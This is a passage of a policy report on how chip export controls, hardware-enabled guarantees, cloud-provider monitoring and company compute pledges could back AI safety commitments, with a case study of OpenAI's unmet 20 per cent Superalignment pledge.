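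A government can combine several of these strategies, for example by negotiating for American models, insisting on being able to switch, and paying into a small pool. Leicht's full project is the exception, because it would use up the money, researchers and bargaining power that the other strategies need. A small pool is also the joint project whose failure would harm its members least, provided they host their own shares. If the coalition broke up, each would still have its chips and a downloaded model to run on them.

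## State control of chips as backing for AI rules

Control over the supply of AI chips lets a state punish others for breaking their promises, whereas a fallback only helps it cope when they do. The United States has most of this power, because American companies design the leading AI chips and US export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology. China, the Netherlands and Taiwan control materials, machines or factories that the chip industry needs.

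How well this power can back AI rules depends on who made the promise. If a company drops a safety commitment, its government can restrict what it sells. If another state ignores an agreed rule, a chip supplier can refuse further deliveries. But a government that runs a licensing system can exempt itself, so the system does not make the government's own promises more credible. The house-buyer in Schelling's example became believable by making a bet with a third person. A powerful state likewise needs someone, or some device, outside its control to hold a deposit that it loses if it breaks its promise.

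### Why compute can be governed

Anyone who has a copy of a data set, an algorithm or a model's weights can make another, so rules about them are hard to enforce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of governing AI through hardware and gives three reasons why compute is different. It is detectable, because training a large model takes a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because few companies make advanced chips and they can withhold them. It is quantifiable, because the number of operations in a training run is a rough measure of how capable the model will be.

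The EU's AI Act relies on the last of these. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 800 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips would take 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the site uses 14 megawatts continuously. A training run with fifty times as many operations, on 100,000 chips, would use 140 megawatts for about five months, and an electricity supplier would be unlikely to miss that.

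Regulators can't yet check the count. Ansari finds that the EU, the United Kingdom and the 2023 US executive order all relied on figures that companies reported, with no independent technical way to verify them. Electricity readings alone can show that a site is busy, but not whether it is training AI or running a climate simulation.

### Licensing

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which would have extended licensing worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Data centres in middle-tier countries would have needed strict security before running the most advanced American models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

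In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on chip exports to China. It had refused licences for chips like Nvidia's H200 by default, and it now considers each application individually. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips. The exporter may ship to China and Macau at most half as many chips as it has shipped to users in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, secure its site and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must also list remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places.

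A few weeks later, officials drafted a much broader rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that almost every export of AI chips, to any country, would have needed US permission. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that exporters could qualify for an exemption if they monitored the chips and the buyer agreed to run software that stopped the chips from being linked into a larger cluster. For a foreign company to get up to 100,000 chips, its government would have had to give assurances to the US government, as Saudi Arabia's already had. US officials might have visited installations of up to 200,000 chips. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March.

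The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. It also requires a licence anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides substantial computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau had long held that remote use of a computer is not an export. The law firm Wiley points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows that position but does not quite abandon it, because the licence applies to the chips and depends on what the data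 centre will do with them.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. At the speed assumed above, those chips would need over a year to reach the EU's 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek used more than twice as many chips of similar speed to serve its customers in February 2025. A data centre can therefore need a licence for running models as well as for training them.

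| Rule | What buyers or sellers must promise | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Secure data centres, in exchange for the right to run controlled models | Never enforced, and mostly repealed |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Customer screening, site security, US testing, a cap on volume | In force |
| Draft worldwide rule, early 2026 | Monitoring, limits on clusters, government assurances, inspections | Withdrawn |
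| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | No large-scale service to companies based in China without a licence | In force, with public comments open until January |

Congress may soon ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill for this ban and two others to the annual defence act.

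Buyers can evade any of these controls to some extent. Even if every buyer complied, the rules would back few promises about safe AI, because they govern who may use the chips and how much of the supply stays in America, but let a licensed buyer train whatever it likes. The H200 conditions show that a safety requirement would be easy to add. A government that can require an independent laboratory to test the chips could also require independent tests of any model a buyer trains on them.

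### Chips in exchange for safety rules

The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed such a bargain in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that used it peacefully. The United States and its allies would commit to regulate frontier AI at home to protect public safety, to share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, and to work together, partly through export controls on chips, to stop states outside the group from undercutting the first two commitments. States would have a reason to join because members get chips and outsiders may not. Haydn Belfield has proposed a similar "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Ansari includes Belfield's proposal among the plans that depend on technology nobody has yet built.

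A supplier can't take back chips it has delivered. Suppose a state values 100,000 chips at 100 and must spend 60 over five years on safety rules to get them. If the supplier sends all the chips at once, the state can drop the rules the next day and save nearly the whole 60. If the supplier sends 10,000 every six months, the state spends 6 each time and receives chips worth 10, so it has a reason to comply until the last delivery. Schelling advised dividing a promise into small steps in this way. Chips also suit this method because each generation soon becomes outdated, so buyers keep wanting the next one and deliveries can continue indefinitely.

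A buyer must also trust the supplier to deliver the chips if the buyer keeps the rules, and not to add new demands halfway through. O'Keefe's first commitment partly addresses this, because the United States would accept the same safety rules it asks of others. But the United States would still need a reason to keep those rules, since no other member could withhold American chips from it.

Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, is the nearest existing arrangement. It began with a declaration in December 2025, and ten governments signed a second in mid-November 2026. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* gives the second declaration's full name as the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore,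 South Korea and the UAE, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026). They agreed to set up five working groups, on AI policy, adoption, supply chains, security hubs and resilience. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the text imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

Pax Silica includes something like O'Keefe's third commitment but not the first. In *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, Combs (2026) describes the aim of Pax Silica as stopping the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology. Its reported goals include joint projects and coordinated export controls. A member could meet all of these goals while its companies released untested models. The working group on AI policy might add safety rules later.

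Signing the declaration does not guarantee access to chips either. Singapore signed in the same week that the United States began to require licences for advanced chips sent there, citing the risk that they would end up in China. The concern may be reasonable, but the requirement makes signing less attractive to other governments, since a partner that promises to protect American technology apparently gets no exemption in return.

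### Chips that carry out rules

Some engineers want to build the backing for AI rules into the chip itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the chip and the outside world and can inspect the data and instructions going in and out. It can also sign statements about a model that others can check without seeing the model, for example that its training took fewer than a given number of operations. If somebody opens the case, the device erases its secret keys, and it can be set to disable the chip permanently.

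The guarantee processor can also enforce rules. It might block a very large training job that lacks a current licence, or block further training of a model that fails a safety test. The owner might have to install an update every three months to keep the chip working. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would write the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states voting together.

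The design could therefore back a powerful state's own promises. Petrie and colleagues describe a *binding commitment*, in which the owner accepts a set of rules that it cannot later remove by itself. The commitment can run for a fixed term, so that a mistaken rule does not last forever. But a fixed term creates a problem near its end. If two rival states have agreed not to train models above some size until 31 December, each will spend the autumn preparing to train larger ones from 1 January, and each will suspect the other of having prepared more.

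Early renewal reduces this risk. Suppose the term is 24 months and the two states renew it every 12. If one refuses to renew, both remain bound for another 12 months, which gives the other time to negotiate or prepare. In terms of the model in which a firm gains *g* by dropping a pledge, the device removes *g* during the term, and the year's notice reduces what a state can gain by surprise afterwards. A longer term gives more warning but keeps a bad rule in force for longer. The commitment also covers only chips with the device, so each state would need to be confident that the other had no large stock of chips without it.

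The same hardware could improve the pooled fallback. Petrie and colleagues describe "controlled deployment", in which a developer's model runs on sealed chips in another country. The users could not copy the model or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not see their work or withdraw their access. With such chips, a European pool could have kept running Fable 5 in June 2026 if Anthropic had agreed to install it beforehand. The compulsory updates would be a risk, because a government that could block the next update could stop the chips within three months. The design can include workloads that no later rule may forbid, and a coalition would want its hospital services among them.

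None of this is ready. Ansari grades each mechanism on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least developed. These include counting operations on the chip, cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and enforcement built into hardware.

| Way of monitoring | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
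| Cloud companies' billing records | Deployable now | They miss privately owned data centres |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Deployable now where operators cooperate | Its 95 per cent accuracy is untested against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on large customers | Near-term | Providers would have to share information |
| Electricity monitoring | Deployable now for rough detection | It can't identify the type of work |
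| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | There is no working prototype |

Security hardware can fit in a small part of a chip. One design would put 10,000 security blocks, each with under 40,000 transistors, on a chip with 80 billion, taking up about half a per cent of it. The hard part is making a device that a hostile state cannot defeat. Ansari argues that this standard is too high, and that it would be enough for tampering to leave evidence, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use. That seems right for a treaty whose members can retaliate after a breach, but less so where one undetected training run would give a decisive lead. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security.

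Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to contain it. If work began now, that point would come between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then chip-making may be less concentrated, in which case more suppliers would have to agree to fit the devices.

A location check could come much sooner. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would require a way to confirm where advanced chips are, through inspections, company declarations or signals from the chip. The last method works because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds to a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. The American chip industry's association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member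 of the association, privately told one of the bill's sponsors that it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

### The June restrictions as a test

The best test so far of state backing for a company's promises came on 30 June 2026, when Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic's models. Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to give government testers early access and report serious jailbreaks, and Lutnick kept the power to require a licence again. That power covered access to a model, but a licence for chips would work the same way.

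The threat seems to have worked, but the evidence is weak. Lutnick said in September that Anthropic had done what officials asked, but outsiders can't check this because the company mainly promised to share things with the government. Anthropic had also let federal testers examine its models before the threat, so it might have kept much of the bargain anyway.

A threat deters a company from breaking a promise only if keeping the promise makes punishment less likely. Suppose that another suspension would cost Anthropic 100. If the chance of suspension is 25 per cent when the company breaks its promise and 5 per cent when it keeps it, keeping the promise is worth 20. If the government is unpredictable and the chance is 20 per cent even when the company keeps its promise, keeping it is worth only 5. The second case is plausible, because in the same month OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 at the government's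 request, without any public accusation that it had broken a promise.

A jailbreak report set off the June order, so a company that keeps its promise to report jailbreaks gives officials a reason to act against it. Unless the government makes clear that it will be lenient when companies report promptly, the threat of suspension discourages the disclosure it is supposed to secure. Suspension is also too drastic a penalty for minor breaches. Officials are unlikely to switch off a model used across the American economy because a report arrived three days late, and companies know this. Smaller penalties, such as a delay to the next release, would be more credible.

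### Reversals, substitutes and other aims

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that the reversals of June 2026 harmed both safety and international governance. The EU, for example, had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days. Chatham House adds that blocking a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one, and that shutting out allied safety institutes leaves governments with less evidence about the risks.

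The rules on chips have also kept changing. The policy on the H200 went from near-certain refusal to case-by-case approval, and the worldwide draft of early 2026 lasted about a week after it became public. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on a large scale now have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions, although the bureau's earlier opinions had allowed remote access. Buyers can hardly treat a licence as a reward for good conduct if the conditions change after they have built their data centres.

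A statute would make chip policy steadier. For 18 months at least, the proposed Blackwell ban would bind a president who has favoured chip sales, just as Schelling thought Congress could strengthen American negotiators by binding them. Congress could also make a promise to supply allies more reliable by writing it into law, but the pending bill only makes a refusal to sell harder to reverse.

Using a chokepoint also encourages buyers to find substitutes. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, China interrupted rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japan then funded mines elsewhere, recycled more and cut its dependence on China from about 90 to about 60 per cent over the following decade. American chip controls have given Huawei and other Chinese designers a guaranteed home market. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said it allowed H200 sales because they would "strengthen the American technology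 ecosystem". Such sales preserve the threat of a cut-off by keeping customers dependent, but they also supply a rival with computing power. A rule-maker therefore does best to make frequent threats but seldom carry them out, which requires the other side to believe them.

The most serious objection is that a state may use its control of chips for purposes that have little to do with safety. The January rule reserves chip supplies for American customers, and in the same week the president imposed a 25 per cent tariff on certain advanced chips that are imported and then sent on to customers abroad (Mayer Brown, 2026). Governments may legitimately want revenue and a strong chip industry, but they may be tempted to keep a penalty that brings in money even after the other side complies.

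State pressure can work against a safety commitment. On 5 June 2026, according to Chatham House, a national security directive required federal agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The government was using its purchasing power to penalise companies for keeping such limits, which are among the promises that outsiders would like them to keep. The Department of War had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the two were in court.

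### Counter-leverage

If a powerful state can't back its own promises, other states might hold it to them by controlling something it needs. China has tested this most directly. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. Since April 2025, exporters have needed licences for seven of them. In October 2025 China announced wider controls that also covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, much as American law covers foreign chips. After talks between the Chinese and American presidents, China suspended the October measures for a year. In return, the United States suspended a rule extending its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, a concession that diplomacy without this pressure had not obtained.

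China has since kept its rare-earth threat in place. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension of the controls was due to end, it extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January, as Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports. The original seven metals still require licences. The threat did not prevent the new American rule on remote access, which came out a week later, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet on 24 November China prolonged the suspension of its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). García-Herrero told the news agency quoted in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) that China needed to stop "this spiral of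 additional export controls".

The Netherlands controls another chokepoint, ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML sells older deep ultraviolet machines to China. A bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of some of these older machines and maintenance of those already delivered, and would give allies 150 days to adopt matching controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that his country "will not be dictated to", according to Quell's *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (2026).

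| What a state can withhold | Main holder | How soon a cut-off hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a running model | United States | Within hours |
| AI chips | United States | Expansion stops at once, but installed chips run for years |
| Rare earths | China | When manufacturers' stocks run out, usually in weeks or months |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | Over years for new factories, sooner if maintenance stops |

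If the United States cut off an AI model in June, a Dutch export ban on new chipmaking machines would affect the output of chip factories perhaps two years later, and would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, where most of those factories are. ASML also depends on the United States, where a subsidiary makes the light sources for its machines. China can retaliate faster by restricting rare earths, but it has used them to bargain over tariffs and export controls, and has shown no sign of using them to press for more careful testing of AI models.

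Dutch control over lithography exports is more useful for bargaining. American controls on chip-making equipment work poorly if the Netherlands does not copy them, so Washington wants Dutch cooperation. The Dutch government could offer it in exchange for written assurances about European access to American models, with a right to relax its own controls if Washington broke those assurances. If the MATCH Act passes, the 150 days would be the time to ask for such a deal.

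## Company control of chips and data centres as backing for AI rules

Private companies own most of the machines on which advanced AI runs. JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, has fewer chips than one customer would need for a very large training run. Companies can also act without waiting for a parliament. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped move the country's critical data to data centres elsewhere in Europe, out of reach of missiles. A company that rents out computing power can refuse to serve a customer who breaks a rule.

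Companies that control chips and data centres could back AI promises without a treaty or a publicly owned pool of chips. They could enforce safety rules on their customers. They could also back their own promises by guaranteeing service to foreign governments or setting aside computing power for safety research.

### Cloud providers as enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that compute providers, the firms that operate large numbers of AI chips, take on duties similar to those of banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and block illegal payments. A provider would protect the models on its machines, record who uses large amounts of computing power, verify what they do with it, and cut off those who break the rules. Far fewer firms can host frontier AI than can run a bank, so regulators would have few providers to supervise. A provider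 can also stop one customer's training run without interrupting other customers' work, which an export ban on chips cannot do.

Cloud providers can do much of the monitoring with billing records alone. The provider multiplies the number of chips a customer rents by their speed and the rental time, which gives an upper limit on the computation the customer could have used for training. The US executive order of 2023 set its main reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, although about 32,000 would be enough if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, a customer with 10,000 chips could complete only 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so the provider would have no reason to look further.

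A customer could exploit this by renting 10,000 chips from each of four providers in turn and moving the partly trained model from one to the next. The full run would exceed the threshold, but no provider's share would be large enough to report. Heim and colleagues compare this to splitting a large bank transfer into small ones. They suggest that providers also monitor how fast a customer is computing and share information with one another.

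Providers can also use software that recognises AI training from power and network use with 95 per cent accuracy, but they would have to check each job it flags before reporting anyone. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were frontier training runs, software with a 5 per cent error rate would flag nine or ten of them along with about 50 other jobs, so about five in six flags would be wrong.

Checking whether a model has passed a safety test is harder still, because the provider would normally need the customer's code and data. Some newer chips have a sealed area that lets a customer prove one fact about its work without revealing the rest, but as of 2024 nobody had fully tested this method for regulation. Providers are therefore much better placed to enforce rules about who trains a model and how large it is than rules about whether it is safe.

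### What the United States has adopted

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large models with potential for malicious use. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the rule as proposed but never finalised. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025.

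The parts the United States has adopted are mostly aimed at China. The Diffusion Rule would have restricted some cloud services for Chinese AI developers, and National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* said its withdrawal seemed to reopen the gap. Guidance from 2025 tells companies to investigate if their chips or support might help a cloud provider train models for a China-based firm, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. The H200 chip licences, which include customer screening, come closest to the proposal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* says buyers who rent out the chips also need permission before models trained on them go to anyone not named in the licence.

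Congress has moved slowly on remote access to chips. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department control such access as it controls exports (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). FDD Action was still campaigning for the bill in late June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026)), a day before two congressmen introduced another bill, under which cloud providers could voluntarily report suspected misuse (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Meanwhile, Rogelberg's *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has let Chinese companies use Nvidia chips inside American data centres under both Biden and Trump.

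None of these measures requires a cloud provider to check whether an American developer has kept a safety promise. Such checks were the more ambitious half of the proposal, and governments have so far not acted on them.

### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Cloud companies have also promised to keep serving foreign customers. On 30 April 2025, during a trade dispute between Washington and the EU, Microsoft announced a set of commitments to Europe. It promised that if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud operations, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure using all legal avenues available". It said it would write this promise into all its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, and that the promise would bind the American parent company as well as its subsidiaries. The announcement does not offer the clause to cities, hospitals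 or private firms.

Microsoft also promised to designate European partners that could keep its services running if a court made it stop. It would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give the partners the legal right to use them. The announcement does not mention putting this promise in customer contracts. Microsoft was already making such arrangements for two locally controlled clouds, Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, but said only that it would pursue them for its own public data centres. The Stack's *Rattled Microsoft promises EU cloud contingency plans* noted that the company's president, Brad Smith, did not specify which code would go to Switzerland. Customer contracts promise compensation if Microsoft discloses data in violation of EU law, but not if customers lose service.

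If the Commerce Department sent Microsoft a letter like the one Anthropic obeyed within hours in June 2026, Microsoft would go to court. The order would apply until a judge suspended it, so European services could stop that evening. Microsoft would still have kept its promise, which was only to contest the order. Directions on Microsoft (2025) points out that the promise's value therefore depends on the American courts. The promise is still useful because a supplier with this clause in its contracts would have to act promptly, whereas in June a customer sued eleven days after the order.

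Under the backup plan, the partners take over if a court requires Microsoft to suspend services, but Lutnick's letter did not need a court. Read literally, the plan would not start while Microsoft obeyed an official's order and waited for a judge. A better contract would start the plan whenever service is lost, whoever caused the loss.

Besides the code, partners would need machines, customers' data and engineers who had rehearsed the switch. For AI services they would also need the models' weights, which the announcement does not mention. If partners took 30 days to build a working service from the Swiss copies, the copies would not help in an 18-day outage.

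The Swiss repository also falls short of *escrow*, in which an independent party holds something valuable and must release it when agreed conditions are met, because Microsoft named no independent holder. If Microsoft controls the repository, the US government could order it not to release the code when a partner asks for it. A partner that already runs its own copy is in a stronger position, although the US government could still threaten the partner's American business, as it threatened the firms that might have used INSTEX.

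### Clouds sold as sovereign

Bleu and Delos belong to a growing market in "sovereign" AI, which reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 per cent of its revenue. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a July review from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), examines what buyers get. It covers the main sovereignty offers of five American companies (Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI) and a selection of smaller firms around the world. It relies on public information and does not try to cover the whole market. It identifies 18 national partnerships with OpenAI, and Nvidia "AI factories" (ready-designed AI data centres) in 25 countries.

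The review sorts cloud offers into three tiers by who runs them. It puts Amazon's European cloud in the second tier, although Amazon owns it, because staff living in the EU operate it separately from the rest of Amazon's network. The table lists that cloud on its own and adds the likely effect of an American order to stop service.

| Type of cloud | Example | Likely effect of an American order |
|---|---|---|
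| An American company runs it, with extra controls over data | Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Service stops unless a court intervenes |
| An American company owns it, and local staff run it | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | The order binds the owner; local staff may be able to delay it |
| A local company runs it on American technology | Bleu (Microsoft), S3NS (Google) | Service continues at first, but updates and support may end |
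| Local staff run it, disconnected from the supplier's network | Google Distributed Cloud | Service continues until parts or software need replacing |

Protection against foreign surveillance does not protect customers from having their service cut off, though buyers can easily confuse the two. Customers can hold their own encryption keys, so Microsoft cannot read their data even if an American court demands it, but the keys do not keep the servers running. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest suspension orders. Meinhardt and colleagues see this as an implicit admission that American law still reaches these services, since the promises would otherwise be unnecessary.

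The review does not count how many offers are built on foreign technology. Its summary says that most of the smaller firms' products are, while the main text says that all these firms depend on foreign suppliers for chips, manufacturing, cloud services or models. Sovereign Australia AI, for instance, uses Nvidia chips. The five large companies' offers are foreign to every customer outside the United States. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have all funded HAI, and one of the review's authors advises Google, but the review's finding that these products can deepen dependence is unfavourable to them.

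A supplier can also withdraw for its own reasons. OpenAI shelved its Stargate project in Britain in 2026 without any order from Washington, so a promise to fight governments in court would not have helped Britain.

### OpenAI's 20 per cent

Companies can also pledge computing power. On 5 July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years, a share potentially worth more than a billion dollars at the time.

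The wording did not specify when the computing power was due. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a source who said the company never explained whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of it in the last year. It was also unclear whether all of it was for the new team, since OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many others to contribute.

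Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount. The team got a share of the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to questions. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both leaders had left.

In passages from an April 2026 *New Yorker* investigation, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team say it had only 1 to 2 per cent of the company's compute. One researcher says most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly told Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, that the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it was keeping better hardware for profitable work.

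The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the pledge referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the later figure to all of the company's compute. If that total had doubled in the meantime, 2 per cent of it would equal 4 per cent of the original amount. Even so, OpenAI failed to deliver in a way its researchers could rely on. It disbanded the team and called the promise unrealistic, which strongly suggests that it did not mean to catch up. The vague wording made a breach harder to prove. On the most generous reading, with most of the compute due in the final year, OpenAI could even claim that it was on schedule, because the four years don't end until July 2027.

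The pledge helped OpenAI keep researchers straight away, before most of the computing power was due. Leike called it "a pretty effective retention tool".

### Compute that a company can lose

OpenAI's managers promised chips for alignment research and also decided every quarter whether to keep that promise. An outside holder would have removed that discretion. For example, OpenAI could have leased the chips to a university and let it choose which alignment projects to run. OpenAI could then have stopped the work only by ending the lease, which the university would have noticed at once. The drawback is that alignment researchers often need unreleased models, and copying those to a university's machines would create another place from which they could be stolen.

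A company can make a forfeitable pledge without moving its chips. It promises a number of chip-hours each quarter, and an auditor checks the usage records. For every missing hour, it owes an outside laboratory more than one hour on the company's machines. If it promised a million chip-hours and used them all for its products instead, it would owe the laboratory more than a million.

| Penalty for each missing hour | Company's net gain if an hour is worth €4 to it | Net gain if an hour is worth €12 to it |
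|---|---|---|
| None | €4 million | €12 million |
| €5 in cash | −€1 million | €7 million |
| 1.5 hours of compute | −€2 million | −€6 million |
| 1.5 hours, but the auditor finds only half the shortfall | €1 million | €3 million |
| 3 hours, and the auditor finds half the shortfall | −€2 million | −€6 million |

Unlike a cash deposit, a penalty owed in computing power grows with the temptation to withhold that power, because the company loses the same resource it wanted to keep. The size of the penalty still has to reflect how much the auditor detects. If the auditor finds only half the missing hours, the company must owe more than two hours for each hour found, or it will not lose by withholding them. The contract should also account for chip speed, so that a company could not meet its promise with its oldest cluster.

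### When the home government gives the order

A company cannot guarantee service if the government with legal power over it orders it to stop. Microsoft points out that it brought four cases against the US executive branch under President Obama, some of them over customers' privacy, and that it was on the winning side of a Supreme Court case about immigrant employees during Trump's first term. This record makes its promise to challenge such an order in court believable. But Microsoft cites no case over an order to stop serving foreign customers, and a hospital that lost service could not wait six months for a court victory.

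A company may also change its position on neutrality. In 2017 Microsoft proposed that large technology companies become a "Digital Switzerland" that would not take sides in cyberattacks, but in 2022 it helped defend Ukraine's networks against Russia. Heim and colleagues take this as a sign of how limited voluntary norms are, though Europeans had good reason to welcome Microsoft's help.

The best design here is a cloud that a local company already operates, with the software, model weights and spare parts on site. Its staff should be able to keep it running without contacting the supplier. For a closed model, the developer would have to install the weights in advance, perhaps on sealed chips that prevent copying. The US government could forbid the installation, so the customer needs to arrange it while relations are good. This design does not protect customers in the supplier's own country,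 where the government also has authority over the operator.

### When enforcement is profitable

A cloud company that polices its customers has commercial reasons to be too strict with some and too lenient with others. Many cloud companies also sell AI models, so they might cut off a competitor and cite safety as the reason. But at €2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations brings the provider about €140 million, which gives it a strong reason not to examine the customer's work closely.

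Financial ties between providers and developers make this worse. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Amazon both supplies cloud services to Anthropic and invests in it. Heim and colleagues warn that companies with such ties have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. In June 2026, however, Amazon told the White House about the flaw in Fable 5, which does not fit that prediction. Amazon also develops models that compete with Anthropic's. Its stake in Anthropic makes sabotage an unlikely motive, but a rival without a stake could have made the same report for that reason.

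Microsoft responds to worries about its market power by saying that customers can leave. It says it hosts more than 1,800 AI models, most of them open-source, and has dropped its fees for moving data to another cloud. Being able to leave limits the harm a biased provider can do. In the same announcement, however, Microsoft offers European cloud firms its software on "more favorable terms than we make available to Amazon and Google". The offer may be a sincere effort to help Europe and also hurt these two competitors.

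The remedy is for a regulator, rather than the provider, to publish the rules and decide when a customer has broken them. The provider would then have to cut off access within a fixed time, and the customer could appeal. Heim and colleagues recommend formal rules and an appeals process of this kind, and also consider licensing providers. Every large provider would need the same duties, or a careless developer would move to the most lenient one. This arrangement would use the companies' speed and technical knowledge under the authority of the state.

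### When the owner makes the promise

A company that owns its chips and data centres does not depend on a provider that could cut off its access to computing power. Heim and colleagues would apply the same reporting duties to internal use, so that a firm could not escape them by saying it has no customers. The staff keeping its records would then be reporting on their own employer. The companies reply that boards and outside auditors can check their work, as the White House accord of September 2026 envisages. An auditor could have told OpenAI's board that the Superalignment team was short of chips, but would have had no power to allocate more to the team.

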